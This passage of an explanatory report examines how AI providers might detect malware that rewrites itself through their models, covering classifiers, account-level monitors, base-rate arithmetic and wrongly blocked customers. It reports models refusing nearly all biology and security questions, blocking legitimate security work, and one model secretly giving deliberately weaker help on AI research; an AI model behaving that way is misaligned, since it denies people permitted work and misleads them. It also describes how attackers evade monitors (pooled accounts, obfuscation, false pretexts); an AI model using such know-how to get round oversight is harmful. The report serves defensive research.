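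Anthropic's figures average roughly 700 exchanges per account, about as many as one computer running PROMPTFLUX's hourly variant would send in a month. Many of the accounts may therefore have looked unremarkable, and Anthropic noted that a typical extraction prompt could seem harmless by itself. The pattern became clear when variations of one prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Comparing prompts across accounts could also link copies of a malicious program that carry different keys.

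The approach works less well when there are few requests. An extractor has to send many because it is collecting the replies, but a self-rewriting program needs only one reply per cycle. To match the 100,000 prompts in Google's example within a day, PROMPTFLUX's hourly variant would have to run on about 4,200 computers, and it has no known victims. Extraction also threatens the providers' business, which gives them a strong reason to build detectors for it. Anthropic listed several classifiers and systems for recognising patterns of behaviour that it had built to detect extraction. Neither its article nor Google's reports up to May 2026 describe a detector designed for programs that rewrite themselves.

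### Automated attacks

APT45's prompts to Gemini more closely resemble those a malicious program would send. Google Threat Intelligence Group reported in May 2026 that APT45 had sent thousands of repetitive prompts to work through known software vulnerabilities and check code that exploits them. The analysts considered this a clear sign of automation and thought the resulting collection of exploits would be impractical to manage without AI.

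Google's analysts could see the repetition once they had the prompts, but they did not say that it had alerted them. They also track APT45's other activities and may have started from an account they already connected with the group. The prompts dealt openly with vulnerabilities and exploits, so a classifier could also have flagged them individually.

Anthropic's main example is an espionage campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Its Threat Intelligence team investigated the campaign, according to *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The law firm Paul, Weiss reports in *Anthropic disrupts first documented case of large-scale AI-orchestrated cyberattack* that Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the operation independently and that the attackers tried to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks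 and government agencies. The attackers had tricked Claude into treating the work as defensive testing for a security firm.

This case is the strongest published evidence that a provider can discover a largely automated attack run through its own service. However, the attack was much bigger than anything PROMPTFLUX could have produced, and it used Claude in nearly every step, so the requests revealed far more about it. Anthropic banned the accounts, notified the affected organisations and added new classifiers, according to The National CIO Review's *Claude at the Center of the First Documented AI-Driven Cyberattack*. Anthropic was also still developing tools to detect such attacks early.

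Attackers can make all these patterns harder to see by spreading their requests over many accounts or mixing them with other people's. Anthropic found one proxy network that managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed extraction traffic with requests from unrelated customers. Google Threat Intelligence Group warned that tools for pooling accounts could mask individual traffic patterns from safety monitoring. It suggested that providers look for the network infrastructure these tools use, which would identify the relay but not necessarily the program sending requests through it.

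### Bans, appeals and missed cases

Providers publish only a tiny selection of the cases they act on. According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), the company banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026. The malware reference site Malpedia lists 37 tracked groups for Anthropic's September report, *Countering misuse of AI*. If each group had used a thousand accounts, those accounts would have made up about 0.3% of that half-year's bans.

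The total was nearly eight times the 1.45 million bans that Anthropic reported for the second half of 2025. It includes bans for breaking any policy, including the one against use from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its service, so it can't be used to estimate how much malware the company stopped. The rise could reflect more misuse, better detection, stricter rules or a wave of automatically created accounts.

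Anthropic also publishes figures on appeals, which are the nearest thing in these sources to a count of wrongly closed accounts.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 |

In the second half of 2025, Anthropic overturned about 3.3% of the bans that users appealed, or 0.12% of all bans. These figures come from *Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs and billing separately*, an article on the developer site DEV that restates Anthropic's numbers. The 2024 figures come from Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025).

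The true number of mistakes is probably higher than 1,700, because some people Anthropic wrongly banned won't have appealed. If the 3.3% rate applied to every ban, there would have been about 47,000 mistakes. That is probably too high, since people who have done nothing wrong have more reason to appeal, although reviewers may also have rejected some justified appeals. Neither estimate can be applied to self-rewriting programs, because a classifier for detecting those might make far more mistakes than one that checks which country a customer is in.

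A provider also can't learn from appeals about misuse it missed. To estimate its miss rate, it needs examples of misuse found another way, such as recovered malware. Google could take the API keys from samples of PROMPTFLUX, HONESTCUE and PROMPTSPY and check whether its classifiers had flagged the accounts before anyone analysed the files. So few programs would give only a rough estimate, and Google's reports up to May 2026 don't include one.

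## Tests of monitors that read requests and track accounts

No provider has published a test of its monitors on recovered self-rewriting malware, so the best evidence on detection rates comes from experiments in which researchers know beforehand which requests are harmful. The experiments published in 2025 and 2026 test misuse classifiers and account-level monitoring on other kinds of misuse, and none appears to include a program that rewrites itself. How well their results apply to such a program depends on what its traffic would look like.

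### Repetition, wording and addresses

A provider can find near-identical prompts by cutting each one into short overlapping pieces and counting how many pieces two prompts share. It can measure how regular an account's timing is by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between requests by their average. This ratio, the coefficient of variation, is close to 0 for a program on a timer and about 1 for requests that arrive at random. PROMPTFLUX's hourly variant would score close to 0, but so would a script that summarises the news every hour.

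Automated clients that have nothing to do with rewriting code also commonly repeat requests. *OllamaDrama* (2026) reports what strangers sent to a decoy AI server. One of the server's interfaces received 31,639 arithmetic questions and 5,592 requests to repeat something, with instructions such as replying with only the number. Most of these clients were probably checking whether the server worked. A rule that flagged repeated prompts with machine-readable answers would have flagged them all.

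Request timing is better evidence of a program's design than of its purpose. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026), a study of AI agents that browse the web, found that Gemini's agent was slow but sent requests at even intervals, Claude's was fast and consistent, and ChatGPT's intervals varied most. The study attributes these differences mainly to the design of each agent system. A provider that already knows what a program does might therefore use timing to recognise it under several accounts.

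Requests for only code are also easy to detect, either from phrases in the instruction or from the lack of prose around the code in the reply. PROMPTFLUX needs code-only replies because a sentence of explanation at the top of a VBScript file would stop the script from running. Data-analysis tools and code editors request only code for the same reason.

The provider can find a key in use from unrelated places by counting the networks and countries that send requests with it each day. Counting individual addresses would work less well, because a phone can change its address several times on one journey. A high count of networks and countries suggests that somebody has distributed software containing the key. Fishbein's search for embedded keys suggests that this software is usually an ordinary phone app. Cloud services that start each job on a new machine can also raise the count, while a program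 on a single infected computer doesn't raise it.

Most research on distinguishing people from programs concerns websites, which serve both. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026) compares visits to test sites by people, conventional scrapers and six AI agents, two of which are marketed as able to get past bot detection. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) points out that agents can use nearly all the same tools as people and ordinary bots, and that a simple script can pose as an agent. These methods are of little use to a company that runs an API, because its clients don't send the mouse movements or browser details that the methods rely on.

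### Traces of the rewriting loop

The self-rewriting loop leaves more specific traces. Suppose a client like PROMPTFLUX's hourly variant sends its first request at 10:00. The API key is in a header, as in any request. The body contains the instruction to rewrite, followed by the program's source code, which includes the same key and instruction because the program will need them again at 11:00. If the rewrite succeeds, the reply also contains both the key and the instruction. At 11:00 the new version sends the instruction again, this time followed by the code the model returned an hour earlier.

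A provider could run three simple checks on this traffic.

| Check | What the provider needs | Lawful uses that also match |
|---|---|---|
| The caller's own key appears in the body or the reply | The current exchange | Debugging a tool with the key left in its source; coding agents that read settings files |
| The instruction also appears inside the submitted code | The current request | Testing a tool on its own source |
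| The last reply comes back as source code in a new request | A fingerprint of each recent reply | Coding agents; systems that improve a program by repeated revision |

The provider already knows which string to look for, so an ordinary processor can search a few thousand characters for the key in well under a millisecond. By contrast, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) warn in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that having a second, comparably capable model read every interaction could double the cost of the service. A match doesn't prove that the program is malware, but a key in source code is a security mistake whoever made it, so the provider could warn the customer without accusing anyone.

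Looking for a repeated instruction is more specific. A developer who pastes in the same script will usually add their own request, such as a question about an error message. That request won't match the instruction stored in the code. When they match, the program has probably submitted itself.

Both checks search for exact text, which the rewriting may alter. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group, PROMPTFLUX's instruction to the model is to write obfuscated code, which is deliberately hard to read. The model might therefore disguise the key and the instruction in the code it returns, and an exact search would miss them in the next request. The first request is the most likely to match because it contains the source as the author wrote it. An author who knew about the checks could avoid them, so they would mainly catch programs by careless authors.

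The provider can recognise a reply that comes back in a later request by storing a fingerprint of each reply (a short number computed from its text) and comparing it with later requests from the same account. If the provider stores several fingerprints per reply, each covering a different part, some would still match after the program changed a few lines. The provider would have to ignore text that the client labels as earlier conversation, or every chat would match.

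Coding agents would still match, since they often submit a file that the model has just edited. But they usually send test results or a new instruction with it, and they stop when the task is done. The closest lawful equivalent may be AlphaEvolve, a Google system that has a model revise a program repeatedly and keeps the versions that score best. Kramár and colleagues used it to design better misuse detectors. AlphaEvolve's requests contain a lot of code that the model wrote earlier, but that code isn't AlphaEvolve's own, and there is no reason for it to include the key or the instruction.

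A client that matched all three checks every hour would almost certainly be rewriting its own code, though it could still be a hobbyist's experiment. All three checks would miss HONESTCUE and PROMPTSTEAL, because neither submits its own source code.

### Misuse classifiers on single requests

The most detailed public error rates for detecting cyber misuse come from Google DeepMind. Kramár and colleagues trained activation probes, small classifiers that take as input the numbers a model computes internally while processing a prompt. Since the model computes those numbers anyway, running a probe takes very little extra computation. The researchers compared their probes with Gemini models instructed to judge the same prompts.

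The harmless test prompts included security questions that experts chose because they resembled attacks, and ordinary coding requests from users of a Google product. The researchers set each probe's threshold on separate data, counting a false alarm on an ordinary prompt as ten times as bad as a missed attack. The table gives the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash and for the probe they selected for further study.

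| Test prompts | Error | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding requests | Wrongly flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Very long prompts full of code | Wrongly flagged | 1.23% | 0.7% |
| Harmless security questions | Wrongly flagged | 6.71% | 14.09% |
| Harmless security conversations | Wrongly flagged | 11.48% | 19.67% |
| Short attack requests | Missed | 8.58% | 8.58% |
| Attacks inside very long prompts | Missed | 3.03% | 6.06% |
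| Attacks that build up over a conversation | Missed | 26.25% | 13.51% |
| Attacks that another model had rewritten as stories | Missed | 42.46% | 20.65% |

When the probe handled clear cases and Gemini 2.5 Flash handled the uncertain ones, about 8% of the total, the overall error was lower than with either method alone, though the error bars were wide. Google has since put probes for cyber misuse into Gemini. But the published figures come from test sets, and Kramár and colleagues don't report how many real attacks the deployed probes catch.

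Both classifiers caught more than 90% of the short attacks, which PROMPTFLUX's open request for help against antivirus software most resembles. If each request had an independent chance of detection, a program sending 24 of them a day would almost certainly trigger an alarm within hours. But the instruction is the same every time, so a classifier that misses the first request will probably miss many of the others.

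The false alarms mainly affect people with a professional reason to ask. The selected probe flagged harmless security questions nearly ten times as often as ordinary coding requests. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports a similar gap in chemistry, where Anthropic's filters for questions about weapons wrongly flagged 1.5% of questions from a general exam and 26% of expert-level ones. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes.

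Google's probes read only the prompt. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer Anthropic system that also reads the reply as the model writes it, and assesses prompt and reply together. A first classifier that uses little compute screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a classifier that uses more. In a trial, the system flagged 0.05% of real customer traffic, compared with 0.38% for the previous generation. People paid to break the system spent more than 1,700 hours on it without finding a method that got detailed answers to all eight test questions.

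Reading the model's reply would help catch a program like HONESTCUE only if the returned code looked more suspicious than the request, and a download routine does not. The 0.05% figure is also a poor guide to how much a filter for malicious code would flag, because Cunningham and colleagues tested for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Few customers have reason to discuss those weapons, while requests to rewrite a script are among the most common that developers send.

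Anthropic lists antivirus bypass, obfuscation and the modification of droppers among the uses that its classifiers for Claude Fable 5 should always block, so PROMPTFLUX's request would fall under at least two prohibitions. Anthropic classes debugging and general IT administration as benign in the same list, so PROMPTSTEAL's requests might well get through. The classifiers might also block a software company's request to obfuscate its own product.

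Anthropic deliberately blocks some harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones, and calls this a safety margin. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the safeguards intervene in under 5% of Fable 5 sessions. That figure includes correct blocks, so false alarms must affect a smaller share. When one outside tester sent harmful single requests for cyberattack planning, exploit development or defence evasion, the model complied with none, even when the tester used 30 publicly known techniques for getting around safeguards. For the later Fable 5.1, Anthropic chose a wider margin because the model was more capable, and accepted that some harmless uses would remain blocked.

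Outsiders have had little chance to check such figures. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* (2025), an evaluation of commercial and open detectors, noted that there was no general public evaluation of the monitoring systems that companies such as Anthropic use internally. Its own tests used single prompts. *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation* (2026) also consists of single prompts, 1,554 in all, drawn from public test sets. Such prompts test whether a classifier can recognise a person asking for malware, a request that closely resembles PROMPTFLUX's but not HONESTCUE's.

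### Monitors that compare requests

Account-level monitoring can use evidence that is too weak to justify action on any single request. Systems older than today's language models used this idea to protect image classifiers, by looking for series of similar queries from someone probing for mistakes.

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, tested the idea against misuse in which a person splits a forbidden question into harmless-looking parts. They simulated users with 10 to 400 past prompts each. For each user, the monitor kept the prompts that a classifier rated most suspicious, up to 30, and a language model judged them together.

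The researchers measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a monitor ranks a randomly chosen harmful case above a randomly chosen harmless one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With the open-weight model Llama-3-70B as the judge, AUC rose from 0.71 when judging single prompts to 0.86 when judging users. A smaller model built for moderation improved only from 0.76 to 0.79. Large amounts of harmless traffic from the same user still caused many more false positives.

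A self-rewriting program with its own account would be easier to detect, because every request in the account shows the same behaviour. If the program uses a stolen key, its requests are mixed with those of a real customer, as in the simulation. The method also assumes that the provider can trace all of a user's requests to one account, which would not be true if copies of a program used different keys.

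In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) dealt with that problem by comparing requests across accounts. They built an attack in which one AI model divided a hacking task among other models, each of which received only what looked like an ordinary engineering job. The monitor scored how suspicious each request was, then grouped it with requests of similar meaning from other accounts. If a group accumulated enough suspicious material, a language model examined its most suspicious requests together.

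The researchers hid 50 such attacks in harmless conversations with coding agents and chatbots. They counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused any of its harmful requests.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Single conversations | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Across accounts | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Single conversations | 55% | 1.47% |
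| 100 | Across accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Single conversations | 85.0% | 9.01% |
| 100 | Across accounts | 85.0% | 4.30% |

Comparing accounts clearly helped, but the results worsened as the share of harmless traffic grew. A large provider probably handles far more than 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one. The extra work caused almost no delay for about 99% of requests, so speed is not the main obstacle.

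Copies of one self-rewriting program would be much easier to group than these attacks, because they all send the same instruction. But the monitor might not benefit from this, because it removes exact duplicates before adding up the suspicion in a group. That makes sense when an attacker sends many different fragments, but for malware with a fixed prompt, like PROMPTSTEAL, a hundred identical requests would count as one. A provider would have to count the duplicates separately, along with the number of accounts that sent them.

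Six people who could see the monitor's internal scores spent two months trying to defeat it, using 1,159 user names. They found that changes in wording could delay detection, so the researchers revised the grouping to compensate. The final design also caught people who reused variants of one trick under different accounts, though it was not built to do so. A program that sends slightly different requests from many infected computers would produce a similar pattern.

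A monitor also has to raise its first alarm at the right time, after the agent's first harmful step but before the attack is complete. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested 17 monitor set-ups on about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents. In some transcripts, a simulated user had split a harmful task into 3 to 13 requests. Monitors that judged the agent's actions separated these transcripts from harmless ones well, with an AUC of 0.95, but all the monitors were poor at raising their first alarm at the right time.

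Late alarms would matter less against a program that rewrites itself every hour, because a provider that failed to stop one version could still refuse to supply the next. The strong result for judging actions probably doesn't carry over to such a program. In these transcripts the model sends the emails and runs the commands itself, but a self-rewriting program only receives text from the model and runs it elsewhere.

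OpenAI already uses some evidence from earlier requests. It has said that it may block a reply, send a prompt to a less capable model or refer a case for enforcement, where automated and human reviewers consider repeated behaviour. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a safeguard that combines safety signals from several conversations, and a model that refuses more often when OpenAI has flagged a user as high-risk. The card reports tests of the combined signals on conversations about self-harm and violence, but gives no detection rate for malware that calls the model.

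### Without records or readable requests

A provider that deletes each request as soon as it has answered it can still run a classifier on the request and search it for the caller's key or a repeated instruction. But it can't keep a collection of suspicious past prompts, compare accounts, or search old traffic for the prompt in a newly recovered sample.

As a compromise, the provider could store suitable fingerprints, which would let it recognise a text it sees again without being able to reconstruct it. To detect PROMPTFLUX's hourly loop, the provider would have to keep the fingerprints of each reply for a little over an hour. A customer's contract may not allow this, since the fingerprints are still derived from the customer's content.

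Private inference limits monitoring further, because the provider's staff and ordinary systems can't read requests even while the model is processing them. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes the usual design, in which the customer's software encrypts the prompt so that only a protected machine at the provider can read it. The machine's hardware signs a certificate identifying the code running inside, which the customer can check before sending anything.

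Few requests use private inference today. By Miller's figures, specialist private-inference providers handle at most 0.5% of the roughly 25 trillion tokens that pass each day through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many companies' models. OpenAI said in November 2026 that it was testing private inference, and both it and Anthropic had already published technical papers on it. If they offered it widely, ordinary misuse classifiers would be unable to read a much larger share of traffic.

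The provider would still know which account sent a request, when it arrived and roughly how large it was. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) found that the timing and volume of encrypted traffic were enough to distinguish different behaviours of AI agents. The study treats this as a threat to users' privacy, but a provider could use the same information to look for misuse.

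A self-rewriting loop should be recognisable from its token counts, because each request consists of the previous reply plus a fixed instruction. If the instruction takes 100 tokens and a reply has 2,040, the next request will have about 2,140. The difference should stay at about 100 even if the code gets longer or shorter. In a chat, each request also includes all the earlier turns, so the difference keeps growing. The provider would need exact token counts, which it probably keeps for billing. Nobody appears to have tested this signal, and it would not show whether the program was harmful.

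The checks could also run inside the protected machine, with only the result leaving it. A classifier could work there much as it does now. If the caller's key travels outside the encryption, the machine would also have to receive a copy of the key before it could search the prompt for it.

The services Miller describes rely on public source code so that outsiders can confirm what the certificate refers to. If a provider published its misuse detector in the same way, malware authors could test their programs against it before release. Account-level monitoring would also require the machine to store earlier requests, but some of these services use the certificate to show customers that the machine stores nothing.

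## Rare misuse and the cost of false alarms

A monitor that rarely makes mistakes can still be wrong about most of the accounts it flags, because nearly all accounts are legitimate. How often its flags are right depends on the base rate *b* (here, the share of accounts that are malicious), the detection rate *d* (the share of malicious accounts that it flags) and the false-positive rate *f* (the share of legitimate accounts that it flags):

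share of flags that are right = (b × d) ÷ (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

Nobody has published a base rate for malware that calls a model, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that 50 of a provider's 1,000,000 accounts are used by malware, and that a monitor catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It flags 45 malware accounts and about 1,000 legitimate ones, so only about 4% of its flags are correct.

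Catching all 50 malware accounts would barely help, because the share of flagged accounts that are malware would still be under 5%. Halving the false-positive rate would raise that share to about 8%. A second check on the flagged accounts helps much more, if its mistakes are independent of the first check's. The table assumes that the second check catches 90% of malware and normally flags 1% of legitimate accounts by mistake.

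| Stage | Malware accounts | Legitimate accounts | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All accounts | 50 | 999,950 | – |
| After the first check | 45 | About 1,000 | 4% |
| After both checks, if independent | About 40 | About 10 | 80% |
| After both checks, if the second repeats half of the first's false alarms | About 40 | About 500 | 7% |

The same result can be calculated using odds. Each independent check multiplies the odds that an account is malicious by its detection rate divided by its false-positive rate. The odds start at about 1 to 20,000. The first check multiplies them by 900 and the second by 90, which brings them to about 4 to 1.

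### Why two checks often make the same mistake

Two checks are independent if a legitimate account that triggers the first is no more likely than any other legitimate account to trigger the second. Classifiers that read the same text are seldom independent. For example, Kramár and colleagues' probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash both flagged harmless security questions far more often than ordinary coding requests. A security tester who triggers a false alarm in one is therefore likely to trigger one in the other.

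A provider can make its signals more independent by combining different kinds of evidence, such as the wording of the requests and the number of unrelated networks that use the key. But both could still flag a legitimate product, such as a security company's testing tool that is installed at many customers' offices with the same key.

Error rates for single requests must be converted to per-account rates before they are used in a formula about accounts. Suppose a filter wrongly flags 0.1% of requests, and an account sends 24 requests a day, or 720 in a month. If errors were independent, about half of all such accounts would trigger at least one false alarm that month. In practice the errors cluster, so fewer accounts are affected, but those accounts are wrongly flagged repeatedly.

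The biggest uncertainty is the base rate. With 5 malware accounts instead of 50, only about 0.4% of the first check's flags would be right, and 29% after two independent checks. A provider can estimate the share of correct flags by having people investigate a random sample of flagged accounts, although some legitimate and malicious accounts will look the same even to a careful reviewer.

### When closing an account is worth the risk

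Whether a 4% or 80% chance of misuse justifies closing an account depends on what each mistake costs. Let *p* be the probability that the account is malicious, *F* the cost of closing a legitimate account (a false positive), and *M* the cost of leaving a malicious one open (a miss). Closing the account has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, and leaving it open has an expected cost of p × M. Closing is the cheaper choice when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which rearranges to:

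p > F ÷ (F + M)

If missing a malicious account and wrongly closing a legitimate one are equally harmful, the provider should close accounts that are more likely than not to be malicious. If a miss is nine times as harmful, the threshold falls to 10%. In the invented example, closing every account that the first check flags makes sense only if a miss does at least 22 times as much harm as a wrongful closure. Closing the accounts that two independent checks both flag makes sense even if a wrongful closure does up to four times as much harm as a miss.

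*M* should include only the harm that closing the account would prevent. If the malware's author can open another account in a few minutes, closing this one prevents little harm, so *M* is small and the threshold rises. *F* also varies. A hobbyist may lose an afternoon's work, while a company that has built its product on the model can no longer serve any of its customers. When malware uses a stolen key, closing the whole account harms a genuine customer even though the flag was correct.

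When safeguards miss misuse, legitimate users can lose access to a model, in addition to the harm to victims. On June 12, 2026, the US government put export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had got around Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Some US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 after the government approved this on June 26, and Fable 5 returned on July 1.

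Every model that Anthropic tested, including its much less capable Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration, so the bypass had given attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and accepted that it would flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The company had already had to withdraw Fable 5 for more than two weeks, and had reason to fear that another miss would harm it as well as possible victims.

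### Why slowing an account needs less proof

A milder measure reduces both quantities in the formula, the harm done to legitimate users and the harm prevented, but it usually reduces the first more. In another invented example, closing a legitimate account does 100 units of harm, and closing a malicious one prevents 100. Slowing a legitimate account does 1 unit of harm, and slowing a malicious one prevents 30.

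Slowing an account is then better than doing nothing once the probability of misuse exceeds 1 ÷ 31, or about 3%. Closing it is better than slowing it only above about 59%, because slowing already prevents part of the harm. The accounts that the first check flagged have a 4% chance of being malware, which is high enough to justify slowing them but far too low to justify closing them.

This reasoning fails when slowing replies prevents almost no harm. PROMPTFLUX's hourly variant would work just as well if each reply took ten minutes. Moving it to a weaker model might not stop it either, since its author wrote it for Gemini 1.5 Flash, which is already a relatively weak model. Against such a program, the useful mild measures are refusing the particular request or asking the customer to explain it.

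Providers already use graded responses. OpenAI runs additional automated checks on some cybersecurity and biology requests, which can delay the reply. After many risky-looking requests, the checks can temporarily apply to everything the account sends to certain models. The customer can retry with a faster, less capable model that doesn't use these checks. OpenAI says a notice about the checks does not in itself mean it has found a violation.

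When a request to Fable 5 is blocked, an older model handles it and the customer's account stays open. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, describes monitoring as a further option between allowing a cyber request and blocking it. An innocent customer who is monitored loses some privacy but no working time.

### Lawful software that behaves like a self-rewriting program

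Evolutionary code search, the method behind AlphaEvolve, produces long, unattended chains of requests. OpenEvolve is an open-source program that works the same way, and anyone can connect it to a hosted model. Its requests repeat much of the same instruction and arrive at machine speed, day and night. They also usually contain test scores, which a provider could look for. OpenEvolve normally revises other programs, but a user could have it improve its own source code.

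The Darwin Gödel Machine, which researchers at the University of British Columbia and the company Sakana AI presented in 2025, is a coding agent that edits its own Python code. It tests each new version on programming problems and keeps an archive of working versions from which to produce more. In one experiment, the agent's score on a set of real software faults rose from 20% to 50%.

A provider would see the agent submit its own source code, including its standing instructions, and would then receive requests from a version the model had written. This would match nearly every sign of a self-rewriting program, except perhaps an API key in the code, because well-designed software stores its key separately. Better detection of self-rewriting wouldn't prevent this false alarm, because the agent would in fact be rewriting itself.

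Automated repair tools send a faulty program and its error message to a model, run the corrected version, and repeat the process if it fails too. Wolverine, a hobbyist's tool from 2023, did this with Python scripts and GPT-4. For a few minutes, the traffic can look like a fast rewriting loop. But each request normally includes a new error message, and the requests stop when the program works, whereas PROMPTFLUX's hourly variant requests a new version even if the old one has no fault.

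Code-protection tools may send requests similar to PROMPTFLUX's. A company that doesn't want competitors to copy its product may ask a model to make the code hard to read without changing what it does. If the company gives each customer a differently scrambled copy so that it can trace leaks, it may send the same source code hundreds of times. At the account level, these requests differ from PROMPTFLUX's because each starts from the original code rather than the previous reply.

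Security work is the hardest to separate from misuse, because it often involves the malware itself. An analyst who asks a model to explain a recovered copy of PROMPTFLUX sends the provider the malware's source code, including its instruction to the model and its API key. A search for the known instruction would find the analyst's account. A check that compares the key in the code with the key that authenticated the request would correctly raise no alarm, because the two would differ. A team hired to test an organisation's antivirus software may go further and request altered versions of a malicious program, as an attacker would.

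Sometimes a malicious request has the same wording as a legitimate one. OpenAI gives the example of a request to find vulnerabilities in "my code", which could come from a developer preparing a fix or from an attacker who has obtained someone else's program. Google Threat Intelligence Group pointed out that the questions the China-linked group asked while posing as a hacking contestant would have been harmless from a real contestant. After the pretext worked, the China-linked group began many later prompts with it and used it to get help with phishing and with tools to control web servers.

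The base rate limits how confident a classifier can be. If 99 contestants and one attacker send the same question, the text alone cannot justify more than a 1% probability that any one of them is the attacker. To justify a higher probability, the provider needs other evidence, such as the account's history, its links to known attackers or the customer's identity.

### Customers whom cyber safeguards wrongly blocked

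In the cases customers have reported publicly, the trigger is usually a security-related request, not a rewriting loop. Outsiders can't check many of these complaints because the customer doesn't publish the whole conversation. The complaints still give a good idea of which work suffers and what customers can do about it.

On February 12, 2026, a developer paying for OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, noticed that it had become slower and seemed different. The developer turned on detailed logging and found that GPT-5.2 was answering instead of the newer GPT-5.3-Codex. The post, *Ask HN* (2026), includes part of the log. The developer later reported that the problem had returned even after identity verification. A reply quoted in the forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* said that affected users could regain access by verifying their identity and that OpenAI planned to add notices about the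 switch. A bug apparently caused some of the flags, and OpenAI seems to have fixed it.

False alarms continued after that. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026) describes dozens of reports of them on Codex's public issue tracker and explains that repeated flags could lead OpenAI to redirect everything an account sent. *Codex CLI's Cyber-Safety Model* (Vaughan, 2026) lists triggers that include normal security work, such as reviewing how a program stores its passwords, assessing a known flaw in a third-party library, and writing a tool that tests software with random input.

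Anthropic's customers had similar trouble. In April, PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that the security researcher Tim Becker could not resume several sessions in which he was developing exploits. Once part of a conversation had triggered the safeguards, they could reject even a simple follow-up, so researchers had to start again. After Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, ordinary programmers complained too. In the support thread *Opus 4.7 is unusable. every request blocked by anthropic usage policy*, the maker of the code editor Cursor replied that it was seeing "a lot of false positives on legit code" from Anthropic's filters and suggested switching to another model.

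Fable 5 drew the widest complaints. Matt Suiche, a security specialist, said in TechCrunch's *Cybersecurity researchers aren’t happy about the guardrails on Anthropic’s Fable* (2026) that asking for secure code was enough to move a user to the weaker Opus 4.8. He thought the filter was reacting to keywords. If so, the safeguard was discouraging people from asking for safer software.

Refusal rates from outside testers are more reliable because the testers know what they asked. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the testing firm Vals AI reported that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. Evaluators reported refusals on about 35% of tasks in Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks. The system sometimes switched to Opus 4.8 partway through and recorded the switch in a separate log instead of the reply.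 An evolutionary search that did not check that log could mix code from two models without its owner knowing.

These results are consistent with Anthropic's statement that the safeguards trigger in under 5% of sessions, since most customers rarely ask about either subject. That figure includes correct blocks and averages over all users, so it is weak evidence of how often the safeguards wrongly block security staff. A practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief UK called it a false-positive rate of roughly 5%, but said that legitimate security prompts had triggered the safeguards much more often in testing.

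Some false alarms were avoidable. Anthropic first gave Fable 5 a very broad biology classifier because a more precise one would have delayed the model by weeks or months. In August 2026, it rewrote the classifier's rules to spell out more exemptions for harmless uses, then retrained it. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports about 85% fewer switches to a weaker model on biology requests. Anthropic said the new version still generally caught harmful requests but gave no miss rate, so outsiders can't tell how much the change weakened protection.

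### Contesting a block

Customers can contest a restriction only if they know about it. Anthropic originally had Fable 5 give deliberately less effective help with requests about developing frontier language models, without telling users. A researcher building something like the Darwin Gödel Machine might have mistaken this for a failed experiment. Willison's *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* describes the outcry that followed and Anthropic's decision to visibly switch these requests to another model instead. Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" (Fortune, 2026) and warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

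For restrictions that customers can see, the published routes are as follows.

| Restriction | What the customer can do | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI suspends API access to a cyber-capable model | Contact support | A seven-day period, unless support restores access sooner |
| OpenAI adds checks to an account | Contact support with the message, the time and a description of the task | Temporary; new risky activity can extend it |
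| Anthropic blocks security work by an unverified customer | Apply for verified access | Target of two days for defensive work; two weeks or more for authorised attack testing |
| Anthropic blocks a verified customer's permitted work | Submit a false-positive form | Not stated |

The OpenAI suspension can affect many people who did nothing to cause it. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* explains that a business can attach a separate identifier to each of its users. If it does, OpenAI may suspend only the user concerned, after human review and warnings. Otherwise, the whole organisation may lose access to the model. For a company that serves thousands of people through one account, these identifiers greatly reduce the harm from a false alarm.

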